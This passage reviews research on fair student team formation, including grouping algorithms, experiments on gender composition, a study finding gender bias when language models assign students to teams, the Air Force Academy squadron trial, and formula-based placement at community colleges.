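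Each student ranks three topics, which are worth 3, 1.5 and 1 points in order of preference. Students who register early for a topic get extra points for it. The algorithm adds 1 to each group's total points and tries to make the product of the results as large as possible. Using a product favors an even spread of points across groups. For example, two groups with 5 points each give 6 × 6 = 36, while groups with 9 points and 1 point give 10 × 2 = 20.

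The researchers compared two of their own procedures and included no outside baseline. One goes through the students and gives each their favourite topic where possible. The other goes through the topics and solves a knapsack problem to find the best set of students for each. Both then break up groups that are too small and move their members elsewhere.

The only real preferences came from 24 students, 8 of them women, in a data science seminar with 16 topics. The topic-by-topic procedure gave more students a topic they had asked for when groups had fewer than six members. The student-by-student procedure produced better gender balance when groups had at least five. Satisfaction fell as groups grew because larger groups mean fewer topics. Twenty-four students can cover 12 topics in pairs but only three in groups of eight. The wishes used with the two Portuguese school datasets were randomly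 generated and spread over 200 and 325 topics, so those results do not reliably predict how satisfied a real class would be.

The problem definition requires the highest possible gender balance, but the published pseudocode has no step that checks a student's gender, so it is unclear how the procedures enforce that balance.

### Mixing skills with a balance floor

In *Fair and Skill-Diverse Student Group Formation via Constrained k-Way Graph Partitioning*, Jenkins, Jaimoukha and colleagues (2023) aimed to group students with different strengths together. They reduced the marks of 54 Imperial College London students in 23 courses to three coordinates per student, so that students with similar patterns of marks were close together. The students fell into three types: below average in maths, above average in maths, and consistent high achievers.

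The next step is integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. For every pair of students, a variable is 1 if they share a group and 0 if they don't. The program maximises the total distance between students who share a group, while meeting a minimum balance and limits on group size. It also needs consistency rules so that if Ann is with both Bob and Carl, Bob is with Carl.

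Their version of balance compares an attribute's share of a group with its share of the whole class. If r is the first share divided by the second, balance is the smaller of r and 1/r. In the class of 30, where a fifth of the students are women, a team of five with one woman gets a perfect 1, and a team with two women gets 0.5. The measure therefore favors isolating women more directly than the original ratio, which gives those teams 0.25 and 0.67.

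The published test used ten of the 54 students, two of whom the researchers assigned an invented protected attribute. Without a balance constraint, the program put both in the same group of five. When at least one such student was required in each group, it separated them, leaving each as the only student with the attribute in their group. The median correlation between members' marks was still low, at 0.19 in one group and 0.17 in the other, but the paper doesn't report the same figures for the unconstrained groups, so the constraint's exact effect on skill diversity is unknown.

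Jenkins and colleagues chose ten students to keep the computation easy. Grouping ten students requires 45 pair variables and 360 consistency rules, while grouping all 54 would require 1,431 variables and 74,412 rules. The department nevertheless used the algorithm to form its second-year tutorial groups that year.

### Equal benefit instead of an even spread

In *FERN*, Kalantzi, Polyzou and Karypis (2020) ask whether each protected group benefits equally from peer learning, rather than requiring an even spread across teams. They describe equal benefit as equality of opportunity, but it differs from the equal opportunity criterion for admissions.

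In their model, a student benefits from any teammate who is better at one or more of the skills the project needs. If one student scores 90 in programming and 60 in statistics, and another scores 60 and 90, they benefit from each other. If one scores 90 in both and the other 60 in both, only the weaker student benefits. A student's benefit is the share of teammates they benefit from, and a group's benefit is the average for its members.

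FERN builds an initial set of teams by adding students to each until their combined skills meet the project's requirements. It then moves students between teams to reduce

F = X − γY + δZ,

where X measures how far teams fall short of the required skills, Y is the average individual benefit, and Z is the variance in benefit between protected groups. The weights γ and δ set the importance of each aim. The algorithm tolerates some moves that make F worse if later moves more than make up for them.

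The baselines included random teams, a genetic algorithm and uniform k-means, which sorts students into clusters of similar ability and gives each team a member of each cluster. In the hardest simulated dataset, about 88% of one group were A students and about 88% of the other were D students. With 400 students, the groups benefited from these shares of their teammates:

| Method | Mostly A students | Mostly D students |
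|---|---|---|
| Uniform k-means | 26.6% | 86.2% |
| FERN, equality between groups only | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| FERN, average benefit only | 98.7% | 92.0% |
| FERN, both | 98.2% | 92.5% |

Aiming only for equality made the weaker students worse off than under uniform k-means. Aiming only for a high average helped both groups, and adding the equality term to that objective changed little.

Uniform k-means left the group with higher grades worse off, because under this definition an A student almost never benefits from a D student. A figure of 98% therefore means that the two groups almost never shared a team. FERN's fair solution here comes close to segregation, and most of its teams would have a balance at or near 0.

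Kalantzi and colleagues also used real grades from the mathematics, computer science and mechanical engineering departments of a large American public university. The records included no protected attributes, so the researchers used whether students had come from school or another college, and how many credits they had transferred, as a rough proxy for social background. In all three departments, students benefited from more than 99% of their teammates, compared with 60–64% in random teams.

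In exchange, fewer of FERN's teams met the skill requirements in the simulation with 100 students (80–85%, compared with 95% or more under uniform k-means). On the real grades, FERN did about as well or better. All these benefits are assumptions about who could learn from whom, and in the main experiments any difference in grades, however small, counted toward them.

### Guarding against isolation

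Team-Maker, part of the CATME set of online teamwork tools, lets instructors ask for teams that don't isolate women or minority students. A computer science course at the University of California, Santa Barbara uses CATME's gender data only to avoid teams with a single member of one gender. A University of Nebraska–Lincoln version of Team Maker spreads students evenly by their survey answers but avoids isolating women and minority students. The University of Edinburgh worked on the open-source program Gruepr partly out of concern about groups with only one woman.

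A rule like this depends on what students disclose. Ohland, Dickerson and colleagues (2023), in *Making engineering education more inclusive through the power of defaults*, tested a new gender question on 1,793 first-year engineering students, and 31% did not allow their answers to be used in forming teams. The developers then removed the option to refuse. Students can now hide their answer from the instructor, but the algorithm still uses it.

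Ohland and colleagues argue that instructors can't work out a student's hidden answer from the teams, because the algorithm starts from a random arrangement. That seems too confident when a course has a no-isolation rule. If a team has one woman, three men and a student whose gender is hidden, an instructor can guess that the fifth student is a woman.

Race is harder to sort into two categories. When the developers let students choose several races or write in their own, 149 students (11.1% of those who shared an answer) gave answers that the old question could not record. An instructor also has to decide whether a Black student and a Hispanic student on the same team each count as isolated or count together as two minority students.

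The best evidence on what a no-isolation rule does in practice comes from the polymers course at Queen Mary University of London. Sun and colleagues found no isolated student in any of its 40 teams, whereas random assignment would have left one in about 15 teams. But the rule also left 19 teams (47.5%) all male. Over six earlier years of grouping by hand, 5.1% of teams had an isolated student and 35.6% had only one gender, though those classes had a different mix of students.

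Teams could avoid isolating students and still include teammates they had requested. Sun and colleagues compared their two-stage method with a single-stage one that weighed friends, grades and isolation together. When the single-stage method weighted friends heavily and searched as much as the two-stage method, it often left someone isolated. With a moderate weight on friends and ten times as much searching, it typically isolated nobody and gave at least one requested teammate to 60 of 61 students in one cohort and all 35 in the other. But in the first cohort, only about 16 of the 52 students who had named two people got both, compared with 46 in the actual teams.

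None of these researchers followed students to see whether balanced teams helped them learn. Queen Mary recorded no formal complaints about the teams, but it didn't survey students, and it introduced a new way of adjusting marks for individual contributions in the same year. *TeamUp* (2026) describes a tool for matching students to projects and outlines a future trial with 200 to 300 students that would compare project grades and use real demographic data to check fairness. According to Sun and colleagues, *Fairness in Student Group Formation*, a 2025 review by Forshaw, Alexandru and colleagues, found little evidence linking any definition of fairness to group work outcomes.

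### Language models as team-makers

An instructor can now paste a class list into a chatbot and ask for teams. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) simulated this with invented classes of 28 students. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 to divide each class into four teams of seven, for interface design, core development, databases and quality assurance. The students' names suggested their gender and one of seven nationalities. Each model made 11,200 assignments.

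Given only names, the models strongly favoured men for core development. Men's odds of being assigned to interface design instead were 88% lower than women's with GPT-4.1, 95% lower with DeepSeek and more than 99% lower with GPT-5.2. Nationality also affected assignments. For example, people with Korean names were more likely than those with Chinese names to be assigned to interface design.

Adding detailed skills helped a great deal. When the researchers gave each student skills that suited two of the four teams, the models chose one of those two 99.2% of the time. But when the choice was between core development and interface design, men's odds of being placed in core development were still 2.5 times women's with GPT-4.1, 2.8 times with GPT-5.2 and 1.4 times with DeepSeek. If a woman had an even chance of either team, a man with the same skills would have a 72%, 74% or 59% chance of core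 development, respectively. An instructor checking one student's placement would see nothing wrong, since either team would be reasonable.

This problem concerns the work students get to do, so it differs from isolation or low balance. The prompt didn't ask for balanced teams, so the experiment can't show whether the models would produce them on request. OpenAI had also released newer models by the time the paper appeared in September 2026. Entezami and colleagues advise instructors to state their criteria and remove unnecessary clues such as names. An instructor who also wants to prevent isolation would then need a separate step that uses gender.

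## What team composition does to students

Instructors who spread women evenly across teams assume that mixed teams are good for students, while those who avoid isolating women assume that being the only woman on a team is harmful. Researchers have tested both assumptions by assigning students to teams at random, which rules out pre-existing differences between students in different kinds of team. The effects depend on which outcome is measured. For example, women have less influence when men outnumber them, but the effects on grades follow a different pattern.

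### Influence

An American undergraduate accounting programme used to place one or two women in each five-person team to keep down the number of all-male teams. In *Strength in Numbers*, Karpowitz, O'Connell and colleagues (2023) tested this policy in 2016 and 2017 on the programme's 535 students, about 28% of whom were women. The researchers randomly assigned most of the women to a team with either four men or two men and two other women. Some men went to all-male teams. The teams attended classes, did assignments and studied for exams together for a semester.

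At the start and end of the semester, each team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the Moon or at sea. Members then voted privately for the most influential person and for a spokesperson, who could win the team $50. The researchers divided women's share of the votes by their share of the team, so a score of 1 means women got votes in proportion to their numbers. For influence, women scored 0.90 on teams with three women and 0.46 on teams with one. For spokesperson, they scored 0.95 and 0.61, though that difference is less certain. None of the 39 lone women won the influence vote in both exercises, but 22 of their 154 male teammates did.

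In an earlier version of the paper, Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020) found that lone women took almost as large a share of the speaking turns as women on the other teams, so they didn't lose influence by staying quiet. But on teams with one woman, speaking more often brought a man nearly six times as many extra votes as it brought a woman. Doing well on the ranking task also brought more votes to men but not to women. In monthly surveys, teammates gradually came to see lone women as more influential, and by December rated them as highly as women on female-majority teams, but the votes after the second ranking exercise showed no such improvement.

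A second experiment, in a general education course, suggests that one female teammate isn't enough. It involved 868 students on 145 mixed teams of six, each with either two or four women. No woman was isolated, but women's influence score was still 0.29 lower on teams with two women than on teams with four. Only 7% of women on teams with two women won the influence vote, compared with 29% of men on teams with two men.

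The researchers also checked whose initial ranking was closest to the team's final answer. That person was a woman on 39% of teams with two women, and a man on 56% of teams with two men. Women in the minority therefore had less effect on the decision as well as less recognition.

Halfway through the general education course, the researchers randomly chose a leader for each team, with women leading half the teams. The job was mostly administrative, such as making sure the team handed in its work. Under a female leader, women's influence rose to roughly their share of the team, even when men were in the majority. A male leader made no measurable difference. The female leader received most of the spokesperson votes that went to women, but slightly more than half of the influence votes that went to women were for her female teammates. The benefit had shrunk by the final monthly survey. The accounting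 teams had no assigned leaders, so the experiments don't show whether leadership would help a woman working with four men.

### Anxiety and confidence

Dasgupta, Scircle and Hunsinger (2015), in *Female peers in small work groups enhance women's motivation, verbal participation*, studied 120 women taking engineering at a public university. Each woman spent 15 minutes solving problems with three teammates who, unknown to her, were trained research assistants. The researchers randomly assigned her to a group of four with one, two or three women, including herself.

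Before the task, the women rated how worried and how eager they felt. The ratio of worry to eagerness averaged 1.14 for women about to work with three men, 0.87 for those with one female teammate and 0.83 for those with two. The difference between the lone women and the rest was about half a standard deviation. Team composition affected the ratio only among first-year students.

Having one other woman on the team reduced women's anxiety but didn't increase their participation. The assistants rated women's participation at an average of 4.85 for lone women, 4.74 for women on evenly split teams and 5.36 for women in the majority. Confidence and interest in an engineering career were lower among women who both worked alone with men and readily associated engineering with men in a reaction-time test.

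These results are weaker evidence about a semester's project than those of the accounting experiment. The assistants rated "participation" by how helpful, motivated and comfortable a woman seemed. They could see how many women were present, although they didn't know the study was about this. The researchers did not track which women stayed in engineering.

### Staying on the course

The main evidence that isolation leads women to drop out comes from an introductory economics course at the University of Zurich. Shan (2020), in *Gender Minority and Education Persistence*, randomly assigned students to study groups and found that women in male-dominated groups were 10 percentage points more likely to drop out than other women. According to The Hechinger Report, 620 students, including nearly 260 women, had volunteered for these groups of four. Men's dropout rate didn't depend on their group.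 Women with strong school grades accounted for the effect, perhaps because they were confident they could succeed in another subject.

Some economists objected that only about 50 women had been the sole woman in their group. A difference of ten percentage points among 50 women is five people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

In *Gender Diversity Improves Performance but Reinforces Gendered Roles* (2026), Shan reports on a later seven-year experiment with 3,060 new university students. Assignment to a mixed-gender study group rather than a single-gender one reduced dropout by 6 percentage points, or 24%. This is consistent with her earlier result, because the first experiment compared lone women with other women, while the second compared mixed groups of all kinds with single-gender groups. Mixed groups could help students on average and still harm women who were alone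 in theirs.

Experiments with whole classes also give mixed results. *Do Single-Sex Classes Affect Achievement* describes a university that randomly assigned students to single-sex or mixed classes for one hour a week. Women in all-female classes were 7.5% more likely to pass their first-year courses and about 9% more likely to continue with economics and business. But Zölitz and Feld found that business students randomly assigned to classes with more women chose specialisms more traditional for their gender. The women were less likely to choose finance and more likely to choose marketing, and their earnings later grew more slowly. Female classmates may help women pass a course without making them more likely to enter a male-dominated field.

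### Grades

In the accounting programme, women lost influence when they were the only woman on their team, but Karpowitz and colleagues found no significant differences in students' grade averages between the types of team.

In Shan's larger experiment, mixed study groups did raise first-year grades, by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. Both women and men benefited, and their well-being improved. Their views of family roles also became more traditional. Shan suggests that working together reinforced those roles, since women tended to coordinate and ask questions while men competed and explained.

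*Gender and Performance in Collaboration* (Coveney, Garcia-Gomez and Bago d'Uva, 2025) studied about 3,200 randomly formed teams, nearly all of them pairs, on a Dutch economics degree. The pairs worked for two months on writing, data analysis and presentations. Compared with all-male pairs, mixed pairs scored 0.15 standard deviations higher and all-female pairs 0.17 higher, even after the researchers adjusted for each student's ability. The gender mix had no effect on later dropout.

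Mixing pairs would raise the class average, but only the men would gain. If two women and two men pair up by gender, the women score 0.17 and the men 0. In mixed pairs, all four score 0.15, so the women do very slightly worse. The women may also do more of the work, since women reported spending more hours on team tasks than men did. Members of mixed pairs, particularly the women, reported the worst team atmosphere and motivation. These reports came from a smaller sample, so the explanation they suggest is less certain than the grade results.

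Some experiments favour mixed teams, but the field experiment in *Gender Diversity is Detrimental to Team Performance* (Frick, Rose and Kolle, 2017) found the opposite.

### The Air Force Academy experiment

Some algorithms try to predict which groups will help students learn, rather than just mixing students. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, tested this idea at the US Air Force Academy, where about a fifth of students were on academic probation. The academy's leaders wanted to raise the grades of the weakest third without harming anyone else.

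First-year students at the academy belong to squadrons, each with about 30 first-years who live, eat and study together and have little contact with other squadrons. The academy had long assigned students to squadrons at random, after spreading groups such as women and recruited athletes evenly, so some squadrons had more academically strong students by chance. Everyone took the same core courses and exams, which made their grades easy to compare.

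Carrell and colleagues used records from six earlier classes to estimate how squadron-mates affected grades. They divided students into thirds by predicted grade average, then measured how each third's grades varied with the share of squadron-mates whose SAT verbal scores were in the top quarter of their class. For the weakest third, the coefficient was 0.464, so a share 10 percentage points higher predicted grades about 0.046 points higher. For the middle third, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

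This difference made regrouping look worthwhile, because the estimates implied that the academy could move strong students from middling squadron-mates to weak ones without hurting anyone. If every student gained equally from strong squadron-mates, moving a strong student would help one squadron exactly as much as it hurt another.

The researchers used an integer program to assign students to squadrons. It maximized the smallest share of high-verbal squadron-mates that any weak student had, while keeping squadrons equal in size and evenly mixed by gender, race and athletic recruitment. It made room for strong students alongside weak ones by moving middling students out, so some squadrons contained mostly weak and strong students and others mostly middling ones.

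In 2007 and 2008, the academy randomly assigned half of its roughly 2,700 new students to these designed squadrons and half to ordinary ones. The table shows the difference in grade points between the two halves.

| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

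The weakest third of students, whom the academy meant to help, did worse, and the middle third did better. The weakest third's loss narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but it is hard to dismiss as bad luck. In simulations that assumed the researchers' prediction was right, the effect on these students was negative in only 39 of 1,000 runs. The loss was concentrated among men.

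The likely cause is that students chose whom to spend time with inside their squadrons. About a quarter of them later answered a survey naming their friends and study partners. If weak students in the designed squadrons had made friends at random, the share of their friends with high verbal scores would have been 11 percentage points higher than in ordinary squadrons, but it was only 0.4 points higher. The share of weak students among their study partners was 17 points higher, of which 12.5 points came from having more weak students around and the rest from whom they chose. Roommate choices in the second semester showed a similar pattern.

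The survey doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. Weak students in the designed squadrons had more study partners with high predicted grades than they would have had by random choice. The biggest change was a 21-point fall in the share of middling study partners. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that weak students may need middling squadron-mates to benefit from strong ones.

Either way, the old records were misleading because the 0.464 coefficient combined the benefit of studying with strong students and the effect of the friendships that form in an ordinary squadron. In an invented example, a weak student has five study partners picked at random. Raising the strong share of the squadron from 28% to 38% gives her an average of 0.5 more strong partners. If the new mix also leads her to study mainly with other weak students, she may gain none. The algorithm relied on the benefit of strong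 study partners, but it changed which friendships formed by removing the middling students.

Closer study of the old records would probably not have revealed the danger. Squadrons with so few middling students had been rare, and the weak students in them had done slightly better than average, though not significantly. During the experiment, the original estimates still held up reasonably well in the ordinary squadrons, and the prediction failed only in the new kind.

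FERN, the grouping algorithm that counts a student as benefiting from any more skilled teammate, depends on a similar assumption. Five people on a project are less able to form cliques than 30 in a squadron, but they can still divide up the work and learn little from one another. An instructor who wants weaker students to learn from stronger ones probably has to plan how they will work together as well as who is on the team.

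### Race, income and language

None of the experiments described so far tested the effect of a team's racial or income mix. Dasgupta and colleagues' 120 participants included only seven Black women and one Hispanic woman, too few to draw separate conclusions about either group.

*Unpacking Diversity*, by Xie, Matz and Fowler, examined records from a large engineering course and found no significant correlation between a team's demographic diversity and its members' final grades. Students from underrepresented minorities appeared to be at less of a disadvantage on more diverse teams, but this correlation may reflect which students joined those teams.

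Contreras, Orsini and colleagues varied the gender and language mix of student groups in a field experiment. In LSE's *Do diverse teams work better*, Orsini concludes that a larger share of women can, in suitable settings, make groups more inclusive and raise standards. An instructor can't use this conclusion to decide whether to spread non-native speakers across teams or put them together.

Evidence about women may not apply to racial minorities or low-income students. Teammates may stereotype a lone Black student differently from a lone woman. A student's family income is also less visible to teammates. A rule against isolating minority students is therefore based more on general arguments about isolation than on experiments with student teams.

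### Spreading women out or keeping them together

In the earlier example of 6 women and 24 men in teams of five, the choice affects men as well as women:

| Arrangement | Lone women | Men on all-male teams |
|---|---|---|
| One woman on each of six teams | 6 | 0 |
| Two women on each of three teams | 0 | 15 |
| Three women on each of two teams | 0 | 20 |

The influence results support the last arrangement, the only one that gives women a majority. The Dutch results support the first, because all-male pairs did worst. But a woman in a pair is never outnumbered, and one woman among four men may not improve a team's work as much. In the accounting programme, which used teams of five, being on an all-male team had no significant effect on grades. The case for avoiding isolation is therefore stronger than the case for spreading women evenly, at least if the instructor cares about who gets heard.

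The middle arrangement would satisfy the usual no-isolation rule, even though women who made up a third of their team still lost influence in the general education course. Making one of the two women the leader would be easy to add, and it worked in that course without changing who was on the team. However, an instructor who always chose women would deny men the experience of leading.

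## Placing new college students by predicted success

At the Air Force Academy, predictions based on old records failed once the academy used them to form squadrons. Colleges that place students by formula run the same risk. Bergman and colleagues tested their placement formulas in a randomised trial at seven community colleges in New York State, and the predictions mostly held up. The formulas put many more students in college-level courses, and pass rates stayed about the same. Some gaps in access to those courses narrowed, but the gaps in who eventually passed changed much less.

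### Building the formulas

The formulas are an example of multiple measures assessment. Five colleges used separate formulas for maths and English, and the other two used one for English only. For each formula, the researchers tried several sets of inputs on past students: school grades alone, test scores alone, both together, and both with other information such as the type of diploma. They kept the set that predicted best after they applied a penalty for each extra input. None of the formulas used race, sex or family income.

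The colleges' usual test, ACCUPLACER, predicted poorly who would pass, particularly in English. Its scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in passing college English, and about 10% in maths. School grades explained roughly another 10% in each subject. Knowing which school a student had attended added little to the prediction, although critics of school grades worry that an A means more at some schools than at others.

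A bigger difficulty was that 37% of the students had no grade average on file. The researchers filled in a value for these students and had the formula adjust for the missing average. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023), a follow-up of the same trial, warns that older and immigrant students may be unable to get an official transcript.

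Faculty chose cut points, the minimum predicted chance of passing, that would keep pass rates the same. A formula that predicts better than the old test can do this while placing more students in college-level courses. In the illustrative spreadsheet for English, the test places 40 of every 100 students in the college-level course, and 60% of them pass, or 24 students. With a cut point of 45%, the formula places 75 students, and 45 pass at the same rate. The colleges' actual cut points ranged from 45% to 67% in English and from 26% to 73% in maths, so a student with a 50% predicted chance of passing college-level maths would be placed in the course at some colleges but not others.

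The trial covered 12,526 students who took placement tests between 2016 and 2018. As each student finished, the software randomly chose whether the formula or the test would decide the placement. Neither students nor instructors knew which one had been used. The researchers recorded both recommendations for every student, so they could tell whose placement depended on the random choice.

### More places at the same pass rate

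In English, the formula moved 49% of its students up to the college-level course and 6% down to a remedial one. In maths, it moved 15% up and 8% down.

The effect shrank from placement to enrolment to passing, because some students put off the course and others failed it. In English, the formula raised the share of students placed in the college-level course by 32 percentage points, the share who enrolled in it in their first term by 14 points, and the share who passed it by 7. In maths, the increases were 6.6, 2.6 and 1.9 points.

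Students placed by the formula attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than students placed by the test, who averaged 3.5. They also earned about half a college credit more, though that estimate is less certain. They passed 63% of the college credits they attempted, compared with 64% under the test. The average student saved $150 in tuition and fees, while the system cost colleges about $140 more per student to set up and run, partly because staff had to type in school transcripts by hand.

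The formula was also better than the test at picking students. In maths, students whom only the formula would have let in passed 61% of their first-term credits, compared with 44% for students whom only the test would have let in. In English, the figures were 63% and 50%.

The English test was almost unrelated to passing, so it had excluded many students whose predicted chances were good. This is a likelier reason for the larger effects in English than the one Kopko and colleagues give, which is lower cut points. In their list, the English cut point was below the maths one at only one of the five colleges that used both.

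### Unwarranted disparity

A gap in placement rates may partly reflect differences in preparation. To separate the two, Bergman and colleagues measured unwarranted disparity. They take the gap in placement rates between two groups among students who would not pass, and the gap among students who would, and average them according to how common each kind of student is. In symbols,

Δ = (1 − μ) × [P(placed | would not pass, A) − P(placed | would not pass, B)] + μ × [P(placed | would pass, A) − P(placed | would pass, B)],

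where μ is the share of all students in the two groups who would take and pass the course if the college placed them in it. A positive Δ means that group A has the advantage.

In the earlier example of 200 students, 100 would pass, so μ is 0.5. The original rule placed more students from group A, but it treated equally able students alike, so Δ is zero. Taking 50 from each group removes the gap in placement rates and creates an unwarranted one:

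Δ = 0.5 × (15 − 25) + 0.5 × (73.3 − 87.5) = −12.1 percentage points.

Students in group A are now 12 percentage points less likely to get a place than equally able students in group B. Because Δ is an average, it can be zero even when a rule violates equalised odds by favouring strong students in one group and weak students in the other.

Calculating Δ runs into the selective labels problem, because a college has no college-level grades for the students it sent to remedial courses.

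The trial solved part of this problem. The formula would let some students into the college-level course whom the test would keep out, and a college that used only the test would never learn how those students do there. In the trial, the random draw sent about half of them into the course, along with about half of the students whom only the test would let in, so the researchers had a fair sample of both groups. They still could not learn how students whom neither system would let in would do, and most of the colleges had many of those students.

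At one college, at least one of the two systems would have let in 99% of the 905 students in English and 93% of the 1,679 in maths. The researchers estimated Δ there twice, first assuming that all the remaining students would pass, then that none would. The table gives both estimates where they differ, in percentage points.

| Placement | White students' advantage over Black students | White students' advantage over Hispanic students | Men's advantage over women |
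|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, by test | 14.6 to 18.8 | 13.8 to 15.4 | 12.8 to 13.5 |
| Maths, by formula | 6.0 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| English, by test | 21.3 | 12.8 | −2.7 |
| English, by formula | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 to −0.4 |

Under the maths test, Black students' placement rate was 18 percentage points below White students', and at least 80% of that gap was unwarranted. In English, the gap was 22 points, and nearly all of it was unwarranted. The formula reduced the disparity in maths by more than half, but the remaining disparity of 6 to 7 points is too large to attribute to chance.

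The formula's near-perfect result in English probably reflects leniency more than accuracy. A rule that lets everyone in has no unwarranted disparity, even if it predicts badly. The estimate for White and Hispanic students is exactly zero with no measurable sampling error, as expected if the formula let in nearly all of them.

### Selective labels and the formula itself

The same problem can undermine a formula, since researchers have to fit it to students whom the old test let in, and those students may differ from the ones it turned away. Bergman and colleagues therefore compared two models at the same college, one fitted only to students who had cleared the test's cut point and one fitted without that restriction.

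In maths, the two models made nearly the same predictions, with a correlation of 0.94, and their average squared errors were 0.23 and 0.22. In English, the correlation was only 0.22, and the restricted model's error was 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the other model. The restricted English model was less accurate than giving every student a 50% chance of passing, which would produce an error of 0.25.

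The subjects differed because, in English, school grades predicted passing less well among students the test had let in than among the rest. A model trained only on the students who were let in therefore gives grades too little weight when it is applied to the others. In maths, grades and maths test scores carried similar weight for both groups.

These comparisons come from one college, and its restricted English model was not the formula the college used in the trial. The trial's formulas were also built on data from selected students, yet across the colleges they placed students better than the test did. A college without a trial could check its formula by letting in a random sample of students just below its cut point and seeing how they do.

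### Gaps in placement and gaps in passing

The formula raised college-level placement rates for nearly every group, but by different amounts. The table adds the estimated effect for each group to its placement rate under the test.

| Students | Maths, test → formula | English, test → formula |
|---|---|---|
| White | 40% → 51% | 54% → 84% |
| Black | 29% → 34% | 37% → 76% |
| Hispanic | 42% → 45% | 51% → 81% |
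| Women | 34% → 48% | 49% → 83% |
| Men | 43% → 44% | 49% → 81% |

Three differences in placement gains remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Black students gained more than White students in English, and women gained more than men in maths. Hispanic students gained less than White students in maths, so their small lead became a deficit. Remedial credits also fell more among students with Pell Grants (federal grants for students from low-income families) than among other students.

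Across the seven colleges, the gap between Black and White students in maths placement appears to have widened, although the change could be due to chance. At the college that supplied the disparity estimates, the gap narrowed from 18 points to 8, so the large fall in unwarranted disparity in maths there may not be typical of the seven.

Kopko and colleagues followed the students for nine terms, or about four and a half years. By then, some groups were still doing better under the formula than under the test. Among Black students, 46.0% of those placed by the formula had passed college English with a C or better, compared with 41.7% of those placed by the test. Among women, the figures were 58.2% and 54.8%, and women placed by the formula also did slightly better in maths. But the researchers found no statistically reliable change in any of the gaps between groups, and about 21% of students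 had earned a credential under either system.

Both findings can hold partly because placement is only the first step. The formula raised Black students' English placement rate by 38 points, but it raised their first-term pass rate by only 9 and their pass rate after nine terms by only 4. Students who started in remedial English had time to catch up, so much of the early advantage disappeared. Among all students, the formula's effect on English enrolment fell from 13.5 points in the first term to 5.1 by the ninth.

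The other reason is that a reliable gain for one group doesn't establish that it gained more than another, because the comparison includes the uncertainty in both estimates. White students' English pass rate slipped from 60.6% to 60.1%, and the gap with Black students narrowed from 18.9 points to 14.1. Given the follow-up's published margins of error, the true narrowing could plausibly be anything from nothing to almost 10 points. In maths there was little sign of narrowing, as the gap went from 13.4 points to 14.3.

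### Students moved up and students moved down

Most students in maths and about half in English would have had the same placement under either system, so averages over all students understate the effect of a changed placement. Kopko and colleagues therefore looked separately at students whom the two systems would have placed differently. The table shows these students' results after nine terms.

| Students | Enrolled in the college-level course, test → formula | Change in share passing it |
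|---|---|---|
| Moved up in maths | 54% → 69% | +8 points |
| Moved up in English | 64% → 78% | +7 points |
| Moved down in maths | 78% → 62% | −5 points |
| Moved down in English | 83% → 71% | −7 points |

Students whom the formula moved up in either subject also earned about three more college credits. Those it moved down in English earned about four fewer, though that estimate is less certain. Kopko and colleagues cite a separate trial in Minnesota and Wisconsin that also found better results for students moved up.

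The losses among students moved down are a problem for any system that places students by predicted success. These students' predicted chances were below their college's cut point, and those predictions may well have been accurate. But the students were still more likely to pass the course if they went straight into it. Kopko and colleagues conclude that wider access may explain the new system's benefits better than accurate placement does.

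### Placing by predicted benefit

A college can't judge whether a remedial course would help a student from her chance of passing the college-level course alone. Suppose one student has a 45% chance of passing college maths if she starts there, and a 25% chance of eventually passing it if she starts in remedial maths. Another student has an 80% chance either way. If the college sets the cut point at 60%, it places the first student in remedial maths, which lowers her chance of passing, and the second in college maths, although a remedial course wouldn't lower hers.

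Placement by predicted benefit compares how each student is expected to do in a remedial course and in a college-level one. This comparison is normally hard to make because the students who take remedial courses differ from those who take college-level ones. The trial made it possible because the draw decided the placement of every student whom the systems would have placed differently (2,913 in maths and 6,829 in English). Bergman and colleagues predicted which placement would lead to more credits using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for kinds of student for whom an effect is larger or smaller.

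It predicted that only 10% of students would do better starting in remedial maths, and 6% in remedial English. A college that followed these predictions would place 90% of students in college-level maths and 94% in college-level English. Compared with placement by predicted success, that would change 63% of placements in maths and 21% in English.

Students who seemed to benefit from remedial English had lower school grades than the others, as expected, but those who seemed to benefit from remedial maths had higher school grades and higher algebra scores. The method doesn't explain this, which is a reason to be careful about using its predictions for individual students.

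This approach would not remove gaps in access either. Judging from the published figures, it would send about 8% of Black students and 5% of White students to remedial English. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the course helps them. Nobody has yet tried the rule on new students, and it could run into the academy's problem. Instructors in the trial noticed no change in their classes and taught as before, but they might have to teach differently if nearly everyone started in the college-level course.

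### Corequisite courses

Many colleges have since changed their placement options by offering corequisite courses, in which students start the college-level course at once and take a support class alongside it. A 2023 survey found that more than three-quarters of community college English and maths departments offered them. The Community College Research Center at Columbia University (CCRC, 2026) reports that corequisites help many students finish their first college-level course sooner.

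This makes a placement mistake less harmful. An under-placed student no longer waits a term or more to start earning credit, but still has to take a support class, often for three credits that don't count towards a degree. An unwarranted disparity in placement would then make one group take more unnecessary support classes, even if both groups start college English at the same time.

According to CAPR's *Multiple Measures*, it was unclear whether students gained from the support or just from starting the college-level course sooner. In *Revealing Readiness*, Cullinan, Novak and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first experiment to compare corequisites with college-level courses alone. Eight colleges tried new placement rules in autumn 2024, and four supplied usable results. As in New York, the researchers focused on students whose placement depended on which rules applied.

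In English, the support class made no visible difference to pass rates. Under the rules that sent these students straight to the college-level course, 14% took a corequisite, compared with 35% under the other rules. About 28% of both groups passed college English that term. Students without the support class had room for other subjects and completed about half a college credit more. This fits Bergman and colleagues' suspicion that corequisites may hold back many students who don't need them, at least near the cut point.

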